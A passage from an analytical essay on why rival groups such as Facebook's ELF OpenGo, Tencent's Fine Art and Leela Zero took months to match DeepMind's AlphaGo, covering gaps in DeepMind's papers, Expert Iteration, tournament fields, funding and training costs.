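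DeepMind's papers mostly described runs that had worked, so they gave other groups little help in diagnosing training problems. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's learning "progressed smoothly", whereas ELF OpenGo's strength rose and fell throughout training. A group that saw such swings could not tell from DeepMind's paper whether they were normal or caused by a bug.

### Where did Facebook's six months go?

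Facebook's second training run reached superhuman strength in nine days, but about six months passed between the AlphaGo Zero paper and the prototype's matches against professionals. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reports that Facebook started work only in early 2018. That leaves about three and a half months to build the system, train the prototype and arrange the matches.

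Nine days is the minimum training time. The figure comes from a run that used 2,000 GPUs after the team had found its mistakes, not from the earlier run that produced the prototype.

Nobody recorded how much of the remaining time went into filling gaps in DeepMind's papers, but finding the missing settings probably took a few weeks at most. The three tests of the exploration constant each covered a third as many batches as the main run, so at that run's pace they would have taken about 16 days in total. Testing virtual loss required only games between finished programs.

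Turning the paper into a working program did not take long either. Pascutto rebuilt the full-size network in two days and released Leela Zero's code within a week. Making a system run well on hundreds or thousands of GPUs took longer, and DeepMind's code, which ran self-play on TPUs, would have solved only part of that problem.

Developers make mistakes even when they can read other programs' code. Wu could consult the open code of Leela Zero, Minigo and ELF OpenGo, but according to Jane Street, he still had major bugs to fix after KataGo's first long run.

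Such errors are easy to miss. In 2018, for example, Facebook reported that ELF OpenGo had beaten Leela Zero 200–0. A day later it corrected the score to 198–2, because a flaw in its setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended.

Minigo is the best evidence that a small detail could set a group back by much more than a few weeks. Its developers had misunderstood how the search should value moves it has not yet tried. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives these moves a starting value of 0, which means an even game if results run from −1 to +1, but a certain loss if they run from 0 to 1. DeepMind's code would have shown within minutes which was meant, but the developers corrected their version only after two large runs in the summer of 2018, which had produced 36 million games between them.

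### Did rivals speed up once they could read how Master worked?

For more than nine months after AlphaGo Master won 60 online games, rivals knew how strong a Go program could be but not how to build one that strong. If not knowing the method was holding them back, they should have progressed faster after DeepMind published it.

| | January to mid-October 2017 | Mid-October 2017 to April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
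| Fine Art's best results | 16 wins and 3 losses in April against top players on its server | 99 wins in 100 even games; 30 wins in 34 games giving professionals two stones |
| Programs that first showed professional strength | DeepZenGo | Leela Zero, Golaxy, PhoenixGo and ELF OpenGo |
| Programs openly based on AlphaGo Zero's method | None | Leela Zero, PhoenixGo and ELF OpenGo |

The number of strong programs grew much faster after publication, and newcomers caught up sooner. Fine Art had needed about a year to start beating champions consistently. Leela Zero took five months to beat professionals, and ELF OpenGo took about four. Hardware cannot explain both results, because Leela Zero's volunteers lacked the exceptional hardware that Facebook had for ELF OpenGo.

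The effect on Fine Art is much less clear, because some of its improvement probably came before Tencent could have used the paper. Golaxy's developers may have started before October too.

During the same months, companies also gained access to faster chips, and the existing teams had more time to improve their programs. DeepMind had already revealed part of its method in May, when Silver told an audience in Wuzhen that Master had learned from AlphaGo's own games, as Okun reported. The October paper described AlphaGo Zero as well as Master. AlphaGo Zero's method was simpler and needed no human games, which may have attracted groups that would never have tried to copy Master.

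The programs' mistakes provide more specific evidence. A reader of the October Q&A estimated that Fine Art ignored a very large capturing race in around 10% of its games against top professionals, and lost a huge group as a result. The reader had seen no such mistake in Master's 60 games. If Master had made one in 10% of its games, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be less than 1 in 500.

The reader suspected the inputs described in the 2016 paper, which counted a group's liberties only up to "eight or more". They did not directly show who was ahead in a race between groups with ten liberties each. But Master used the same hand-designed inputs as AlphaGo Lee, so its advantage more likely came from the new network and training, which DeepMind had not yet published. The 10% figure is one observer's impression, though, and nobody has tested this explanation.

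The October paper also showed rivals which changes were worth making. On the day it appeared, Pascutto (signing as GCP, 2017) noted that DeepMind had gained far more from residual networks and a combined policy and value network than members of the mailing list had reported from similar experiments. He wrote that a team that chose the wrong design would not come close.

### Someone else had already published the central idea

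In May 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London published a method they called Expert Iteration, which uses a search to train a network that then guides a better search. DeepMind had submitted its own paper on the same approach a month earlier.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. They tested the method on a small 9×9 board in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

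They also found a reason to train the network on the search's visit counts for all moves, as AlphaGo Zero does, rather than on the search's top move alone. The network trained on visit counts was no better at predicting the top move, but it played about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit counts show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can focus on more important decisions.

The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Olympiad since 2009. The researchers could not obtain a newer version, which was about 250 points stronger on a larger board.

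The May version of the paper covered only the policy half of AlphaGo Zero's method. Anthony and colleagues developed their value networks before October but published them after DeepMind's paper. They trained these networks on quicker games played by the apprentice, because using the expert's own games, as DeepMind did, would have taken far more computing than they had. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation for training as they did.

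The Expert Iteration paper pointed out that many machines could share the work over slow connections, because each search result takes up less than a kilobyte. Leela Zero's volunteers relied on the same property six months later. But there is no public record of a rival applying the method to Go before October 2017.

Rivals had good reason to hesitate before October. Success on a board with 81 cells did not prove that the method would work on one with 361 points, and training without human games had a poor reputation. Silver said that DeepMind's own early attempts had been quite unstable. A company would have had to commit thousands of chips to a method that had beaten one Hex program. After October, rivals knew that the same approach had produced the strongest Go player in the world.

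### Did rivals lack human games?

Tanksley and Wunsch give a different reason for the slow start. They write that attempts to replicate the first AlphaGo "really went nowhere" because few people had access to hundreds of thousands of games between strong players. In their account, AlphaGo Zero removed this obstacle by learning without human games.

Fine Art contradicts the first part of this, since it trained on human games and was beating world champions within about a year. Tencent had an advantage because it owned a popular Go server, but DeepMind owned none and took its 30 million positions from about 150,000 games on KGS. Smaller developers found human games too. Pascutto's older program, Leela, had learned from them, as had Facebook's Darkforest.

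Tanksley and Wunsch are right that many more groups tried to rebuild AlphaGo Zero than the first AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero's simpler design may explain this better than the lack of data. It needed only one network, while the 2016 program had several separately trained parts. Pascutto called AlphaGo Zero's whole training procedure "not very complicated at all".

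## How many groups were trying?

About 30 programs entered the main computer Go tournament in both 2016 and 2017, but few of their developers had the money and staff to catch up with DeepMind. In March 2017 only Fine Art and DeepZenGo had both a company's support and a team aiming for AlphaGo's level. By mid-2018 about five programs were well funded, and most had already beaten top professionals. The small field probably lengthened the delay, but it was small partly because training was expensive.

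### Entrants and serious rivals

The website computer-go.info lists tournaments between Go programs from the 1980s to 2017. Forum and mailing-list posts cover the Chinese tournaments of 2018.

| Date | Tournament | Entrants | Programs with a large known backer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | UEC Cup, Tokyo | 32 | Darkforest; Zen, whose backer had only just joined |
| March 2017 | UEC Cup, Tokyo | 30 | Fine Art, DeepZenGo, Darkforest |
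| August 2017 | World AI Go Open, Ordos | 12 | Fine Art, DeepZenGo |
| April 2018 | Fuzhou | 8 | Fine Art, PhoenixGo |
| June–July 2018 | Tencent's tournament | 11 | Fine Art, Golaxy, ELF OpenGo |
| August 2018 | World AI Go Open, Nanning | Unknown | Golaxy, ELF OpenGo |

The number of tournament entrants is a poor guide to the number of serious rivals. A tournament in Nagoya attracted 40 programs in 1997, long before any of them reached amateur dan level. Interest among hobbyists later fell. The regular full-board tournaments on the server KGS had 10 to 14 entrants in 2010 but 4 to 6 in 2017. Most of that decline came before AlphaGo, so DeepMind's success did not cause it.

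Most of the leading entrants in the March 2016 UEC Cup ran on modest hardware. *UEC cup 1st day result* (Yamashita, 2016) reports that Crazy Stone used 24 processor cores and no GPU, while two other programs in the top eight had one GPU each. Yamashita's own program, Aya, ran on a rented Amazon machine with four GPUs. AlphaGo Lee had used 48 TPUs in Seoul that month.

Some entrants were also extremely weak. A Chinese program called Oracle lost all five of its games at Ordos in 2017, and a forum member following *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017* (2017) judged it worse than 20 kyu.

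### The tournaments of 2018

In 2018, the tournaments had fewer independent projects than entrants. According to Vargo's thread, TSGo, which played at Fuzhou, was a version of the Japanese program AQ. In Tencent's tournament, Octopus was apparently a variant of Leela Zero. Leela Zero played with an unofficial 40-block network that a volunteer had trained partly on ELF OpenGo's games. The ELF OpenGo entrant seems to have been the copy already running on Tencent's Go server, so Facebook may not have taken part.

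*Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition will be held in June* (Yamashita, 2018) lists four programs from China, three from Japan, two from South Korea and one each from Belgium and the United States. Fine Art won all seven of its preliminary games, Leela Zero won six, and ELF OpenGo, Golaxy, AQ and Octopus won four each. Fine Art then beat AQ 3–0 in the semi-final and Golaxy 7–0 in the final (trohde, 2018, *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition*). Fine Art had lost one game to Golaxy in an earlier round, so Chiculture was wrong to report that no program had beaten it.

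These scores partly reflect differences in hardware. One member of the mailing list had heard that Leela Zero was using six GPUs and ELF OpenGo only one, and nobody outside Tencent knew what hardware Fine Art was using.

*2nd World AI Open Tournament* (Uberdude, 2018) reported that Golaxy won in Nanning in August, with AQ second and Octopus third. Tencent's Fine Art did not enter. AQ had one named author, Yu Yamaguchi, but finished ahead of ELF OpenGo. An individual could therefore compete with the freely available programs in 2018, although Fine Art, a closed program, remained well ahead.

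### The serious teams

| Program | Start | Backer | Known staff | Known hardware | First strong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkforest | May 2015 | Facebook | One researcher, plus an intern at first | 4 GPUs for training | January 2016: third in a KGS tournament |
| Fine Art | Early 2016 | Tencent | 13 | Unknown | February 2017: about 90% wins against champions online |
| DeepZenGo | March 2016, from the older Zen | Dwango, University of Tokyo | Two main developers; others unknown | 4 GPUs for play in 2017; training unknown | Spring 2017: high win rate against professionals |
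| CGI (Taiwan) | 2015 | National Chiao Tung University | 5 in 2016 | 4 GPUs for play in 2016; training unknown | August 2017: second at Ordos |
| Dolbaram (South Korea) | 2013 or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | November 2015: won a tournament in Beijing |
| Baduki (South Korea) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | June 2018: eighth of 11 in Tencent's preliminaries |
| Leela Zero | October 2017 | None | Pascutto and about 500 volunteers a day | Home computers | April 2018: beat professionals |
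| Minigo | Late 2017, from the older MuGo | Computing from Google | Unknown | 600–800 TPUs | Summer 2018: beat every professional who tried it |
| PhoenixGo | Unknown, after October 2017 | Tencent | 6 named authors | Unknown | April 2018: won at Fuzhou |
| ELF OpenGo | Early 2018 | Facebook | 7 named authors | 2,000 GPUs | April 2018: 20–0 against professionals |
| Golaxy | April 2018 by its developer's account, probably earlier | NCF Group | Unknown | Unknown | April 2018: 28 wins in 30 games against professionals |

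Author lists give only a rough idea of staff size, because they do not show who worked full time. Information is also most incomplete for the Chinese and Korean programs, which makes budgets hard to compare. Other companies may have tried without saying so publicly. Sixth Tone mentioned in 2018 that Alibaba, another large Chinese internet company, also had a Go program, but gave no details.

The Taiwanese team, CGI, was a small university group that got close to the leaders in 2017. At Ordos, it beat both Fine Art and DeepZenGo in the preliminary rounds, then lost the final to DeepZenGo. CGI's developer, Wu Yicheng, still considered Fine Art the strongest of the three, according to Gong and Guo in *China comes second in first World AI Go Open*. The team had started work on its neural network in December 2015, before DeepMind published anything about AlphaGo.

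### Why did Facebook stop and then return?

Facebook was working on Go before most people had heard of AlphaGo. Yuandong Tian had joined the company in 2015 as a computer vision researcher and had hardly played the game. That May, he suggested the project to an intern, Yan Zhu. Zhu left in August, and Tian continued alone. According to *FML-based Dynamic Assessment Agent for Human-Machine Cooperative System on Game of Go* (2017), the network in Facebook's program, Darkforest, was trained on four GPUs in a single machine.

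Darkforest did well for such a small project. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) reported that it held a steady 5 dan on KGS once they added tree search, which put it about level with Zen and Crazy Stone. In March 2016 it finished second to Zen at the UEC Cup.

Tian (2016), in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, explained the gap between Darkforest and AlphaGo largely by the size of the two efforts. Darkforest was one researcher's exploratory project and had taken eight or nine months, only three or four of them at full effort. AlphaGo was a flagship project that had lasted 18 months. Its paper had 20 authors, and at least four or five of them had years of experience with computer Go. Tian also tried to rebuild AlphaGo's fast rollout policy from the paper. His version predicted expert moves about 30% of the time, compared with 24.2%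 for DeepMind's, but Darkforest still did not reach AlphaGo's level.

Facebook published Darkforest's code in June 2016, and Tian moved on to programs that play first-person shooter games and to the theory of neural networks. Synced's *Ready, Set, Go! Meet Yuandong Tian* (2017) credits AlphaGo with getting Tian interested in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Neither Tian nor Facebook seems to have said publicly why the work on Go stopped.

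Facebook gave up a large lead over Tencent. By Tencent's own ratings, its program Fine Art was at 5 kyu in early March 2016, about nine ranks below Facebook's Darkforest, and had reached amateur 6 dan by the end of June. The ranks may come from different scales, but Tencent's team of 13 evidently overtook Facebook's one-person project within months. Facebook had a better program to start from and could have built a similar team.

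Facebook returned to Go in early 2018 with a different aim. Tian and Zitnick wrote that they wanted an open-source system that taught itself to play at a professional level, and hoped it would inspire other researchers to find new uses for the technology. In a later talk, Tian listed questions that DeepMind's papers had left open, such as which parts of the method mattered most and whether it was universal. Facebook could study these questions without being first. Its ELF software was meant for many games, so work on Go could also help other projects.

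### Why did so few large companies enter?

A strong Go program was worth little money. Anders Kierulf, who wrote the program SmartGo, tried and failed to persuade Microsoft to start a Go project before he left the company in 1999. Prizes were small compared with the cost of training. Golaxy won 200,000 yuan in Tencent's tournament and 450,000 in Nanning, according to its developer's *Golaxy Brief Introduction*. The two prizes totaled just under $100,000, while a training run as large as ELF OpenGo's would have cost roughly $500,000 on rented TPUs.

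Prestige was a stronger motive, but most of it went to the winner. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016) reported that in December 2015 Tian had spoken of a "friendly rivalry" with DeepMind and of the pride of being the first company to conquer Go. Shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote "We're getting close" in a post about Darkforest, reproduced in the British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*. After AlphaGo's victories, a second program with the same ability would have attracted much less attention.

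Some prestige was still available in China and Japan. Yang reported that Tencent was competing in AI with Baidu and Alibaba, and that the Chinese government was encouraging all three. The head of the Chinese Go Association said that Golaxy's match with Ke Jie was partly meant to show how advanced Chinese AI had become. This may be why Chinese companies produced three of the five well-funded programs of 2018.

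Yoji Ojima, who developed Zen as a personal project, said he approached Dwango, a Japanese video-sharing company, because he lacked the resources for deep learning and the servers it needed. Dwango agreed to back him and assigned its own deep-learning expert. The new team aimed to beat AlphaGo within six months to a year, according to a translated announcement in *Deep Zen Go* (pookpooi, 2016).

Nobody could beat AlphaGo in public after it retired in May 2017. Hassabis and Silver moved DeepMind's team to other problems, which suggests they saw little left to gain from Go. But AlphaGo's retirement cannot explain any delay in matching it before then, and the rival program Fine Art had been beating champions since February.

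No large company seems to have published its reasons for staying out. Kierulf (2015) made the best forecast in *Go at Facebook*, two months before DeepMind's announcement. He thought that Zen and Crazy Stone were in no danger from Facebook and Google while those companies looked for general solutions to general problems, but that things would get interesting once such companies set out to beat the strongest human players.

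### Did well-funded newcomers catch up quickly?

If a lack of competitors caused the delay, a well-funded group should have caught up soon after it entered. Facebook's second attempt fits this. Facebook lagged the AlphaGo Zero paper by six months, but it began ELF OpenGo at least two and a half months after the paper came out. At the same pace, a group that started in October 2017 would have finished in early February. Late entry could therefore account for up to 40% of the lag. The true share is probably smaller, because Facebook benefited from the AlphaZero paper, which did not come out until December.

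It is less clear whether more competitors would have shortened the 11-month lag of Tencent's Fine Art. Tencent became interested in Go on the day DeepMind's first paper appeared, so almost none of the lag came from a late start, and another competitor would have shortened it only by working faster. DeepZenGo had a backer from March 2016 and a much older program to build on, but it was slower. In November 2016 it lost the first game of a match to the veteran professional Cho Chikun, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016). That same month, Fine Art won five of its six games against Park Junghwan.

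The timing of results in 2018 also suggests that more competitors would have made only a modest difference. Leela Zero, Golaxy, ELF OpenGo and PhoenixGo all showed professional strength in April despite very different budgets, which suggests that most groups needed several months to build and train such a program. But the Fuzhou tournament at the end of that month may have made the dates look closer than they were.

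### Did high costs keep competitors out?

Training costs are much of the reason so few small groups competed. David Wu told the Go platform Yike Weiqi, in *我为什么要开源KataGo?* (2020), that in the years just after AlphaZero, self-play on a full-size board was almost entirely out of reach for anyone but large organisations and online volunteer projects. He started KataGo partly to change that. By 2020, he said, one gaming GPU could train a program to strong professional level in a few months.

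The field grew as costs fell. A 2020 tournament in Fuzhou had 20 teams, 15 of them Chinese, compared with eight teams in the same city in April 2018. Several of the eight finalists in 2020 had built on KataGo, which itself finished ninth. However, these teams could start from Wu's code and trained networks, so the larger field reflects free copying as well as cheaper training.

High computing costs are a weaker explanation for the absence of large companies. Training with the 2016 method took 4 GPU-years, which would have cost far less than a year's salaries for 13 people. AlphaGo Zero's method needed much more hardware, but companies such as Facebook already owned it. For them, a Go project mainly meant taking chips and researchers away from other work, and a Go program offered little in return.

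The effects of cost and competition therefore overlap, and adding them would count some of the delay twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag was six months. Free computing would have cut it by four months, partly because more groups would have joined. Several more rich companies entering at the old price would have cut it by three. Together these reductions come to seven months, which is more than the whole lag.
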